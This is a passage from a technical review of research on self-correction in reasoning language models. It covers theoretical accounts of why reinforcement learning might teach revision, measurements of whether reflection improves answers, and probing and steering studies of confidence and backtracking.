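Zhao and colleagues' first theorem follows from GRPO giving every token in an output the same advantage, so the reward trains the decision to retry or stop as directly as it trains the sampling of answers. They call this "balanced", but their worked example shows the problem that Ildiz and colleagues set out to fix. A model that gets 7 × 8 right 60% of the time answers 54, tries again, answers 56 and stops. The output earns an advantage of 0.5, so training makes the model more likely to try again after a wrong answer and to stop after a right one. But it also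 reinforces the answer 54, and the net push on the score that controls right answers is −0.10. Outputs that are right first time push the other way, and across many outputs the reward favours better first attempts.

The second theorem concerns the penalty for drifting from a reference model. This penalty is summed over tokens, so an attempt of several hundred tokens contributes several hundred terms, while a decision contributes one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty restricts changes to sampling but leaves deciding relatively free to improve. They also argue that supervised fine-tuning resembles such a penalty without a reward to counteract it, so it teaches a model to write reflective text but not when to act on it.

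This part of the argument is weaker. In the 7 × 8 example, the penalty cancels about four-fifths of the push towards trying again, because another attempt adds more penalised text. The penalty therefore does constrain the decision to revise. The example also gives the penalty the same weight as the reward, whereas the experiments used a coefficient of 0.001. A penalty that small can hardly explain a large difference between the two kinds of training.

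The experimental difference is large. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers, either by imitating solutions that included retries or by GRPO with an outcome reward. They then tested it on several other problem sizes, with 100 problems for each. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Digits | Before training | Imitation with retries | Reinforcement learning |
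|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 5 | 5 | 94 | 92 |
| 3 × 6 | 1 | 49 | 90 |
| 3 × 7 | 4 | 4 | 72 |
| 3 × 9 | 1 | 0 | 34 |

To separate the two skills, they fitted a formula that simplifies to

accuracy = *p* × (1 − *r*) ÷ [*p* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*)]

Final accuracy is the share of right answers among those at which the model stops. If every new attempt is as likely to be right as the first, a model that is right on 20% of attempts, always keeps right answers and rejects half of its wrong ones would finish at 33%. The reinforcement-learning model was close to this on the hardest problems. Both trained models nearly always kept right answers, but on problems of unfamiliar sizes the imitation model almost stopped rejecting wrong ones, while the reinforcement-learning model still rejected 40–60% of them. The imitation model's first attempts also deteriorated faster, so better decisions about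 which answers to keep explain only part of the gap between the two models.

The same network judges answers and fixes them, so learning to fix them could interfere with learning to judge them. In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) propose that joint training is stable if and only if a measure of this interference stays below 1. They also argue that models overlook their own errors exactly when small disturbances do not die out during generation, a condition they express as a spectral radius of at least 1.

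The proofs do not support these exact thresholds. The stability proof sets two other quantities to 1 without a good reason. A related proof, about when a marker such as "Wait" triggers a correction, derives the reverse of the inequality in its theorem. It is reasonable to look for interference between the two skills, but the paper gives little reason to expect problems at 1 in particular.

### Getting out of dead ends

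A model trained to imitate only flawless solutions gets no examples of recovering from a mistake. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves how harmful that can be. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning that a program can check the outcome.

This account represents reasoning as a walk through a maze. The walker reaches a fork with *W* branches, one of which ends at the target. Each branch contains a row of *K* "diamonds", and each diamond is a pair of points joined by *L* parallel paths. The walker chooses each move based only on its last move, with no information about the target. After pretraining, it chooses at random among the available moves, including going back the way it came.

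Imitating the shortest routes makes the walker's forward moves certain but doesn't change its backward moves, because no shortest route contains one. When the walker turns back from a dead end and crosses a diamond, it has one path out and *L* paths back in, so it gets out with probability 1 ÷ (*L* + 1). Otherwise, it now goes straight to the dead end again. With five parallel paths, the recursion in the proof gives an average of about 25 steps to leave a branch with one diamond, 213 with two and 1,580 with three, compared with 3, 5 and 7 for a direct retreat.

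In the reinforcement-learning version, the walker earns a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty for each step. Wei and Kim prove that it learns to continue in whichever direction it is already moving, forward or back. Its time to find a target grows in proportion to *W* × *K*, compared with *W* × *L*^*K* after imitation. In a simulation with 15 branches, 15 diamonds per branch and five parallel paths, the trained walker needed about 900 steps on average.

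Much of this gap comes from the choice of examples. Wei and Kim also prove that a walker trained to imitate the reinforcement-learning walker's routes, retreats included, searches just as efficiently, which weighs against the general claim that imitation cannot teach revision. A program that prevents the walker from repeating a move also greatly reduces the search time after ordinary imitation, to the order of *W* × *K* × *L*. Like a critique loop, the program supplies from outside something the walker has not learned.

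The maze leaves out the hardest part of self-correction, which is judging whether an answer is wrong. A dead end has only one exit, so the walker has to turn round whether or not it has detected a mistake. The run also stops as soon as it reaches the target, so the walker can never abandon a right answer, which makes the damage rate zero by construction. The proof does show that a reward can turn random backtracking into efficient backtracking.

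Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, study how a model works out where an attempt went wrong, which Wei and Kim leave out. In their theory, a model makes an attempt, marks one step as a mistake, makes that step less likely and tries again. Suppose a solution has 60 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds about once in 650,000 tries. If the model could always find its first mistake and resume just before it, it would need 16 attempts on average, because each step would fail an average of 0.25 times before succeeding, giving 15 failed attempts and one successful one.

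The theorem also holds when reflection is imperfect. The model only needs some fixed chance of finding its first mistake after encountering it several times, and the base model must give every correct step some probability. The number of attempts needed then grows polynomially with solution length, whereas independent sampling can need exponentially many. But if reflection catches only mistakes in the second half of an *n*-step solution, the chance of a correct first step does not improve during the first 2^(*n*/2) attempts.

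Wolf and colleagues give a narrower account of how training could produce this behaviour. They assume that training adds one attempt at a time, and they derive the best next attempt given the earlier marks. If 80% of the marks are right, each mark should divide the odds of the marked step by four. They acknowledge that this is not a model of full reinforcement learning. It describes a good extra attempt, but leaves open whether GRPO would find it. They also assume that a model never resumes from a step it has rejected. Real reasoning models often do, and Wolf and colleagues blame such loops for many failures.

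### Why easy problems matter

All of these accounts apply only if the model sometimes succeeds during training. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that the mix of training problems can determine whether the model learns anything.

The task gives a one-layer transformer two separate chains of *n* points and a starting point on one of them. The model must name the end of that chain. It writes one point after another until it names the end of either chain, and it earns a reward only if that end is the correct one. At first, it is slightly more likely to step forward than back, and it sometimes jumps to the other chain.

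A jump makes the reward uninformative, because the model is then equally likely to finish at either end. If the model has a 10% chance of jumping at each step and otherwise steps forward, it arrives without jumping 59% of the time from five steps away, but only 0.5% of the time from 50 steps away. From 50 steps away, its reward is therefore close to a coin toss, whatever it does along the way.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a model learns to step forward almost every time if a fixed share of its training problems start near the end of a chain. The training time grows polynomially with *n*, and the method then works from any starting point. If every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for an exponentially long time. The proof assumes exact average gradients and training of only part of the network, but the researchers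 found the same pattern in experiments without those simplifications.

The same effect appeared in a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on systems of arithmetic equations and tested on problems of difficulty 15. The model scored 52.9% after training only on problems of that difficulty, and 96.2% after training on a mixture of difficulties 1 to 15. Even a mixture that stopped at difficulty 10 gave 91.6%. Training only on very easy problems failed.

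The proof shows that step-by-step reasoning emerges, which is not the same as self-correction. A model could also earn nearly full reward by moving back and forth along the right chain until it reached the end, but training suppresses the backward steps. Easy problems might still help a model learn to revise by giving it more successful revisions to learn from, but they also produce more correct first drafts, which makes indiscriminate revision more harmful. The theorem does not establish which effect would be larger.

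### Why training might remove reflection again

Reflection takes time and earns no reward directly, so it is not obvious why outcome reward would favour it. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) treat a thought as an action that changes only the model's internal state, and they count later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. They prove that under these assumptions the best possible policy never thinks, because it could go straight to the action that thinking would have led to.

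Thinking can still appear before training reaches that policy. A round of improvement selects a thought only if the current policy already does better after the thought than before it. Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a row of ten positions and a goal at one end. The policy moves away from the goal in one internal state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, the policy learns to switch to the useful state before moving. After four rounds, it switches only when it is far from the goal, and after ten it never switches.

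In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about language models. A model can maximise the ordinary reward by memorising the answers to its training problems, so reflection is not guaranteed to emerge. When extra tokens are not penalised, a model that reflects can earn the same reward, which may be why reflection sometimes appears.

They propose a different objective, under which the model is uncertain which answer is right and benefits from finding out. In their example, four answers are equally likely. A fixed policy succeeds a quarter of the time, while an adaptive one tries the answers in turn and always succeeds. But the adaptive policy receives a reward after each try, much as Reflexion does with its answer key, and a language model facing a new question usually gets no such feedback.

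These results are compatible with the derivation at the start of this section. The derivation describes which way the reward pushes an imperfect model, while the optimality results describe where training would end if it could continue until the model was perfect. At that point *p* is 1, and there are no errors left for revision to fix. A language model trained for a limited time on thousands of hard problems may never come close to perfect.

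### Testing the theories on large models

In a large model, one set of weights controls all the quantities in the derivation, so training that encourages revision of wrong drafts may also encourage it for right ones. GRPO also estimates its gradients from a limited number of samples, and can miss a rare but useful revision that an exact average would include. These differences make it risky to carry a theorem over from a maze or a pair of chains, but several of the predictions are testable:

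- **Which drafts the model revises.** Researchers could measure *w*, *s*, *r* and *b* at checkpoints throughout training. Revision of wrong drafts should grow most on problems where it often succeeds. A model that cannot tell its drafts apart should revise less once *p* passes *s* ÷ (*s* + *b*).
- **The role of the drift penalty.** Zhao and colleagues' experiment could be repeated with no penalty and with a much larger one. If the model learns to reject wrong answers equally well without it, their second theorem does not explain the result.
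- **A dip before the improvement.** In Wei and Kim's maze, backtracking from the middle of a branch can get worse early in training, because a walker facing backwards there may simply have turned round by accident. Frequent early checkpoints could show whether language models go through a similar phase.
- **Easy problems and repair.** Ran-Milo and colleagues measured accuracy. The same comparison could track the repair and damage rates, to see whether easy problems teach a model to correct itself or only to get more first drafts right.
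- **Reflection on familiar problems.** If Hanna and Corrado's result carries over, a model trained for a long time on a small, fixed set of problems should gradually stop reflecting on them. Testing it on new problems at the same time would show whether it had lost the habit or had only memorised the answers.

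## Measurements of whether revisions improve the answer

Theory can describe when revision should help, but researchers have to measure how much it helps in finished models. They compare a model's answers before and after it reflects, compare chains of thought with and without a change of mind, or alter the text to see whether the answer changes. Their results sometimes conflict, partly because they define revision differently.

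### Answers before and after reflection

Reasoning models often continue after reaching an answer. To determine where the draft ends, *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to record every line in each chain of thought that gave a candidate answer. It counted the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection. People checked 426 of these candidates and judged 94% of them correct.

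The researchers collected 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models, on five sets of maths problems. Over 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, meaning they left the answer unchanged. Corrective reflections, which changed a wrong candidate answer to a right one, mostly made up less than 2%. Accuracy rose by about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points between the first candidate answer and the final one, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of R1, generated 30% of its tokens after the first candidate answer, and its accuracy rose from 89.1% to 90.6%.

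The 2% figure is a share of all reflections, not a repair rate. Most first candidates were already right and each chain contained several reflections, so few reflections had an error to correct. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 81.2% to 84.7%, so reflection removed 3.5 of its 18.8 points of error. If the extracted candidates are accurate, reflection repaired at least 19% of the model's wrong first candidates.

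An early-stopping experiment is a check on those candidates. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect when Qwen3-8B had written its first candidate, then ended the reasoning there. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | First candidate, as extracted | Stopped at first candidate | Full chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7 | 77.9 | 82.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 70.8 |
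| AMC | 91.6 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7 | 76.9 | 80.2 |
| MATH-500 | 92.2 | 94.4 | 97.4 |
| Average | 81.2 | 80.9 | 84.7 |

The two methods agree on average but not on individual benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, reflection seems to add 7.5 points if we trust the extracted candidates, but stopping the model early lowered the score by only 3.3. Some of the first candidates counted as wrong were probably extraction errors. On AIME 2024, stopping the model early gives the larger estimate, perhaps because the detector sometimes stopped the model before it had settled on an answer.

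Stopping at the first candidate answer saved 30% of the tokens but lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, which means about a quarter more wrong answers. A less strict version let the model continue to its third candidate on problems where reflection seemed likely to help. This saved 24.5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points.

The researchers also tested what models learn from examples of reflection. They cut correct solutions off after one to six candidate answers and fine-tuned two conventional models on the shortened solutions, keeping the number of training tokens equal. With solutions from Qwen3-8B, models trained on examples with six candidates scored 4.05 points higher than models trained on examples with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points. In another test, the researchers varied the share of examples that contained a corrected mistake from 0% to 100%.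 This made no consistent difference to accuracy, and the chance that a right candidate would follow a wrong one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. It improved a 7-billion-parameter model's first answers by 7.7 points but increased the contribution of later reflection by only 0.1 points. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. This fits the earlier derivation, in which better first drafts mattered more than any change in revision. But both models had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's long chains of thought, so the comparison cannot show how reinforcement learning affects a model that rarely reflects.

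### Changes of approach during training

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tracked revision during training. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems, cryptic crosswords and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, and also trained two larger models on maths. Every 50 training steps, they sampled eight answers per problem at each of four temperatures, which control how random the output is. They used GPT-4o to identify shifts, points where the model abandons one approach for another. A reasoning chain counted as containing a shift only if it also included a cue such as "wait".

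Shifts appeared in 6.3% of more than a million chains, and they did not become reliably helpful later in training or at any particular temperature. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, chains with a shift were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for chains without one.

That comparison is misleading because about five-sixths of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. In maths, which is a fairer test, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without, and the gap shrank to about eight points when the researchers controlled for which problem the model was solving. They found no clear effect on crosswords using the same analysis.

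Even the eight-point gap does not show that shifts make answers worse. A model is presumably more likely to change approach when an attempt is going badly, so the chains with shifts might have failed anyway.

The paper also sets a stricter test for an "aha moment", the kind of sudden insight DeepSeek described. The test requires that earlier checkpoints failed on the problem and rarely shifted, and that chains with a shift now do better than average. Only 1.8% of samples qualified. The test excludes models that routinely correct themselves, so this figure does not measure how often models repair their errors.

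These results may not apply to strong reasoning models. The small model's maths accuracy rose only from 31% to 35% during training. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1, but they report its shift rate as at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another. They also report 54% accuracy for R1 on MATH-500, while Kang and colleagues measured 98.4% for the later version. Strict answer matching or a short length limit may have lowered R1's score.

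The researchers got a different result when they triggered reconsideration themselves. They asked the small model every question again, adding an instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on maths rose from 0.322 to 0.406. The model corrected 50,574 answers that had been wrong (about 23% of them) and made wrong 23,500 that had been right (also about 23%).

With equal rates, the whole gain comes from the model's low starting accuracy. A model that started at 90% would lose about 18 points. On crosswords, the second pass added less than half a point.

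The triggered version is a critique loop, whereas a spontaneous shift depends on the model's own judgement about when to reconsider, which seems to have been poor in this model.

### Errors in the model's own text

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the knowledge or because it never starts to check. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these causes by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The blind spot is then

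blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's text ÷ accuracy when it is in the user's)

A model that corrects 80% of the errors in the user's text but only 28% of those in its own has a blind spot of 65%, close to the average of 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so these models could often correct their errors but didn't start doing so on their own.

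Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, and adding "Wait" nearly closed the gap between them and conventional models. DeepSeek-V3 recovered from 56.7% of the errors in its own text without the word and 90.2% with it, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 recovered from 90.8% without it. With thinking mode off, adding the word raised Qwen3-14B's recovery rate from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above its 84.3% with thinking on. On these tests, then, reasoning training mainly made models more likely to start checking their text.

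Both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on reasoning traces can teach that habit. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in training data. The median was zero in ordinary fine-tuning examples and 30 to 170 in two large collections of reasoning traces. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 such traces reduced its blind spot by 76%.

The planted errors make self-correction look easier than it is. Some are as simple as claiming that 1 + 1 is 3. When Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to catch, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have known the right answers to the rest. Every test item also contained an error, so the benchmark cannot measure how often "Wait" leads a model to abandon a right answer.

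*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), a study of four conventional models, concludes that the main obstacle is failing to notice errors during reasoning, and that inserting expressions of uncertainty steers models away from wrong paths. But even when the researchers located the error for them, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

### Decorative steps

A correct check does nothing for the answer if the model ignores it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the influence of individual steps by slightly changing the numbers in them. After each step, they made the model answer immediately and recorded its confidence in the answer it had originally given. They did this once with the preceding text intact and once with the numbers in that text altered too. The score is

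true-thinking score = ½ × (change in confidence with intact text + change in confidence with altered text)

with both changes counted as positive. Suppose altering a step moves the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier text is intact, and from 0.30 to 0.24 when it is not. The score is then half of 0.02 + 0.06, or 0.04. The researchers call steps with scores of 0.005 or less decorative.

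By this measure, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote on the MATH benchmark were decorative, as were about 35% of those written by the much larger Kimi-K2.6. Some of these decorative steps were self-checks. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers before a correct check, and the model used the altered numbers and got a wrong answer. But most decorative steps were ordinary calculations, so the problem is not specific to reflection.

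Experiments that shortened the chains support the idea that many of these steps were unnecessary. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy of Nemotron3-Super-120B. Fine-tuning a smaller model from the same family on shortened chains reduced the average length of its chains on MATH from 732 to 488 tokens, while its accuracy stayed at 88%.

The score probably underestimates some useful steps. It depends on the answer the model gives immediately after a step, so a decision to try another method could score close to zero even if that method later solves the problem.

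### An open-ended task

Maths problems have one right answer, which makes it relatively easy to tell whether a revision worked. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) used a task with many acceptable answers but strict rules. Eight models were asked to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. People tend to say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

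Each model wrote four items, and three language models judged whether they were clear, valid and not copied from the existing test. The program then listed the failed items for the model and prompted it to explain the failures and try again. The share of valid items rose from 0.23 to 0.44.

A second attempt alone explains most of that gain. If each failed item had another 23% chance of success, the share of successes would reach 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.41. The program also retried only the failures, so the score could not fall. When models had to invent items, they ended at 0.28, below the 0.31 that the same calculation gives. They reached 0.60 when they could adapt existing trick questions, above the expected 0.49, so reflection may have helped there.

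Among second attempts that failed, 85% broke the same rule as the first attempt. Chance alone would give about 75%, because a few kinds of failure accounted for most failures. The models often explained that they must not copy and then copied again. Models marketed as reasoning models improved no more than the others.

Weatherhead and colleagues show that a model can explain a failure fluently and then fail again. But the model was prompted to reflect after an outside judge had found the fault, so the experiment does not test whether it would notice the fault unprompted. Human raters also agreed only moderately with the judges.

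### The value of confirming a right answer

One reply to these findings is that a model has to check right answers in order to find wrong ones. If 89% of its first answers were right, a perfect checker would confirm 89% of them. We would therefore expect an accurate model to confirm most of its answers, whether or not its checks are any good. To judge the checks, we need to know whether the model confirms wrong answers as often as right ones, and the 90% figure from Kang and colleagues combines the two.

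This justifies some checking, but less than models do. Magistral-Small, one of the eight models in that study, checked more on easier problems, where it had less to gain, giving an average of 9.3 candidate answers on MATH-500 and 3.9 on the harder AIME 2024.

### Harder problems

Reflection might also matter more on difficult questions than on ones a model can answer almost immediately. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this with DeepSeek-R1-0528 and the open model gpt-oss-120b. They cut off chains of thought at successive points and made the model choose an answer. They also used a second language model to check whether the same text had indicated an answer yet.

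On MMLU-Redux, which has broad exam questions that mostly test recall, the forced answers usually matched the final one from the start, long before it could be inferred from the text. The researchers call this performative reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the forced answers began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. For R1, they improved at almost the same rate as the answers the second model inferred from the text. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for gpt-oss.

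Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the model's internal confidence shifted a lot. They could not consistently match the timing of these events to the confidence shifts, so a visible change of mind may indicate that a question is hard without showing when the model's answer changes.

Other evidence for this reply is mixed. In the early-stopping experiment, Qwen3-8B lost the most on AIME 2025, its hardest benchmark, but the extracted candidates do not follow that pattern. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) measured how often reasoning and conventional models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reached the right answer despite at least one detected flaw in their reasoning. On MATH-500, reasoning models did so 40.8% of the time and conventional models 17.8%. On the logic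 questions of LogiQA2, the order reversed, with 11.1% for reasoning models and 24.5% for conventional ones, so difficulty alone does not determine where recovery helps.

### Corrections before the first full answer

*First Try Matters* counts revisions only after a complete candidate answer, which is its most serious limitation. If a model corrects an arithmetic error halfway through its reasoning, before giving a candidate answer, the result is counted as a correct first answer. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote 77% of its reasoning before the first candidate. Some of the improvement in first answers after reinforcement learning could therefore come from better self-correction.

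Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *FoE*. They divided chains of thought into a first solution and later alternatives. In Qwen3-8B, reflection was 62.5% less frequent in the last solution than in the first. The researchers also inserted prompts signalling that an early step was wrong. The model properly corrected the error 67.1% of the time during the first solution, but only about 5% of the time during later ones, when it usually changed the wording and kept the faulty logic. Because the prompts signalled the error, 67.1% is not a rate of spontaneous correction.

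Jiang and colleagues report that later solutions turn right answers wrong more often than they correct wrong ones, including for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. Kang and colleagues found a gain of 2.9 points for the same model on the same competition. The two studies divide the text differently, and a wrong later solution does not always become the model's final answer. This may explain why the results conflict.

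Nyandwi and colleagues counted self-correction anywhere in the chain. They sampled eight answers from Qwen3-4B to each of 250 maths problems and compared answers to the same problem. In the thinking version, chains that contained self-correction were 27 points more accurate than those without it. The difference was eight points in the conventional version. Expressions of doubt alone made no difference to accuracy in the thinking version.

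This is the opposite of the result from d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, who also compared answers to the same problems. Qwen3-4B is a much stronger reasoner than their 1.5-billion-parameter model, and fixing one step is a smaller change than abandoning an approach. But the judge in the newer study saw the correct answer, and may have been more likely to label a revision as self-correction when the final answer was right. The true advantage could therefore be smaller than 27 points.

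Wolf and colleagues avoided that problem by directly measuring a chain's chance of reaching the right answer. They stopped a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at various points on AIME 2025 problems, sampled many continuations and recorded how often they were correct. Most self-corrections changed that rate very little, some lowered it, and a few raised it a great deal. The researchers looked only at chains that eventually succeeded, which probably makes the corrections look more useful than they are. Repeating the measurement on failed chains and on larger models would give a fairer estimate of how often a correction helps before the model has a full answer.

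## Evidence from inside the network

A chain of thought can show that a model changed its answer, but not whether the network had detected a mistake. To find out, researchers examine activations, the numbers the network computes for each token at each layer.

A linear probe predicts a property from those numbers by multiplying each one by a weight, adding up the results and comparing the total with a threshold. If an activation were just (0.9, 0.2) and the weights were 2 and −1, the total would be 1.6, and a probe with a threshold of 1 would classify the draft as right. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples and test them on new ones. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

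Steering tests whether a direction in the activations can change behaviour. Researchers average the activations from examples of a behaviour, subtract the average for other examples, and add the difference to the activations while the model writes. If the behaviour becomes more common, the direction can cause it. But the added difference may be larger than any that occurs naturally, so the model may not normally use that direction.

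Many of the models in these studies were trained by distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning traces, rather than by reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, for instance, learned to imitate R1's chains of thought, including its revisions. Studying distilled models can show how a network carries out revision, but not directly whether reinforcement learning produces it.

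### Probing for right and wrong answers

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied five distilled models and QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning. They split each chain of thought at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find the intermediate answer in each piece and label it right or wrong. They trained a small probe to predict these labels from the activations at the end of each piece. Many of the best probes were linear.

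The main measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that the probe scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the ROC-AUC was 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on a set of logic questions. For the 32-billion-parameter distilled model, it exceeded 0.9 on AIME problems. The probe's scores worked fairly well as probabilities, with an average error of 0.01 to 0.14 across models and tests.

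Probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, but one trained on GSM8K scored only 0.56 on the logic questions. This makes a single, general signal for correctness less likely. A probe might also be partly detecting easy questions, which the model usually gets right, rather than errors in a particular draft.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model acted on this information by using the probe to choose when R1-Distill-Llama-8B should stop on MATH. Stopping at the first answer with a predicted chance of being correct above 0.85 saved about 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was up to five points less accurate for similar savings. The model therefore often kept checking answers when its activations already contained good evidence that they were right.

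A probe on the conventional model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worked much less well. Training on long chains of thought may strengthen the signal, but the training in this comparison was imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

### From confidence to backtracking

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, tested whether an internal confidence signal can control revision. They used Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, whose training included reinforcement learning, and a distilled DeepSeek model, all with 32 billion parameters. The models proposed an answer about eight times per reasoning chain, but about 87% of the chains contained only one distinct answer.

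After each proposal, the researchers inserted a sentence asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 9. They subtracted the average activation for low-confidence answers from the average for high-confidence ones. Adding this difference to the activations at the end of a proposal made a word such as "Wait" 22 to 34 percentage points less likely to come next, depending on the model. Subtracting it made such a word 36 to 42 points more likely.

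Continuous steering towards confidence from the middle of a chain removed an average of about four later proposals and 1,323 tokens, with little loss of accuracy. But steering Olmo 3 from the first token lowered its score on the 2026 AIME from 80.8% to 75.8%, so some of the doubt removed was evidently useful.

Cheng and colleagues also examined the models without steering. In Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, activations tended to point further in the confident direction when the model was about to settle on its answer, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. In the distilled model, the correlation was zero. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened the link between confidence and stopping, since an outcome reward favours good decisions about when to stop. However, this compares only two models with one, and they differ in more than their training method. Measuring the link throughout training, as Cheng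 and colleagues suggest, would be a much better test.

### Parts of the mechanism in base models

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origins of backtracking in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used GPT-4o to identify backtracking in the model's chains of thought, and ran those chains through both the model and its base, Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, they computed a direction from activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the preceding sentence.

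The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model increased how often it wrote "wait" and "hmm" about as much as adding its own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

The base model therefore already represented something about text that leads up to a change of mind, and fine-tuning connected that representation to backtracking. Exactly what the direction represents is unclear. It did not simply raise the probability of "wait", and it was often active when no backtracking followed. Ward and colleagues describe it as one component of a larger mechanism. The base model was reading another model's text, so the result does not show that it could have started a revision itself. Liu and colleagues found no reflective phrases in this base model's own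 answers.

The closest evidence from a model trained by reinforcement learning comes from Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown using R1-Zero's recipe. The trained model lists attempts and marks each one as working or not. A linear probe usually predicted these marks with over 90% accuracy, and steering the model with the probe's direction could make it accept a failed attempt or reject a successful one.

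The researchers then looked at attention heads, the parts of a network that bring in information from earlier tokens. They found that 33 of the 576 heads attended to the target number when the model reached the right answer. Disabling just three of them made the model reject correct solutions and continue searching in nearly all 300 test cases.

The base model could also play Countdown in this format when given five examples. Disabling the 33 heads disrupted its checking too, while disabling the three heads had a weaker effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. That is plausible, but they chose the three heads by studying the trained model, so we would expect those heads to matter more in that model. The five examples also showed the base model how to check, and Countdown answers are easier to check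 than answers to most tasks.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce reasoning models' performance by steering their base models. They first sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's chains into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. For each category, they trained a direction that pushed the base model towards the reasoning model's next token. The combined system then works as follows:

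1. Both models predict the next token, and if they agree, the system writes it.
2. If they disagree, a classifier uses the reasoning model's activations to choose a category.
3. The system adds that category's direction to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token.

The researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models this closed:

recovery = (steered accuracy − base accuracy) ÷ (reasoning model's accuracy − base accuracy)

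On GSM8K, for example, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5% alone and 95.5% with steering, while its reinforcement-learning version scored 97.2%. Steering recovered about 94% of the gap between the two models. The table shows recovery averaged over three sets of maths problems.

| Reasoning model's training | Parameters | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 billion | 95% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 billion | 81% |
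| Reinforcement learning | 7 billion | 62% |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 billion | 68% |
| Distillation | 1.5 billion | −2% |
| Distillation | 8 billion | −3% |
| Distillation | 14 billion | 19% |
| Distillation | 32 billion | 20% |
| Both (QwQ-32B) | 32 billion | 20% |

The average is 76% for the models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11% for the distilled models, which matches the average over two of the three problem sets. The average over all three is about 8%.

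Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours its base already has, while distillation also teaches new ones. This makes sense, because distillation can demonstrate habits the model lacks. But they acknowledge that low recovery after distillation could also mean their method failed to find the right directions.

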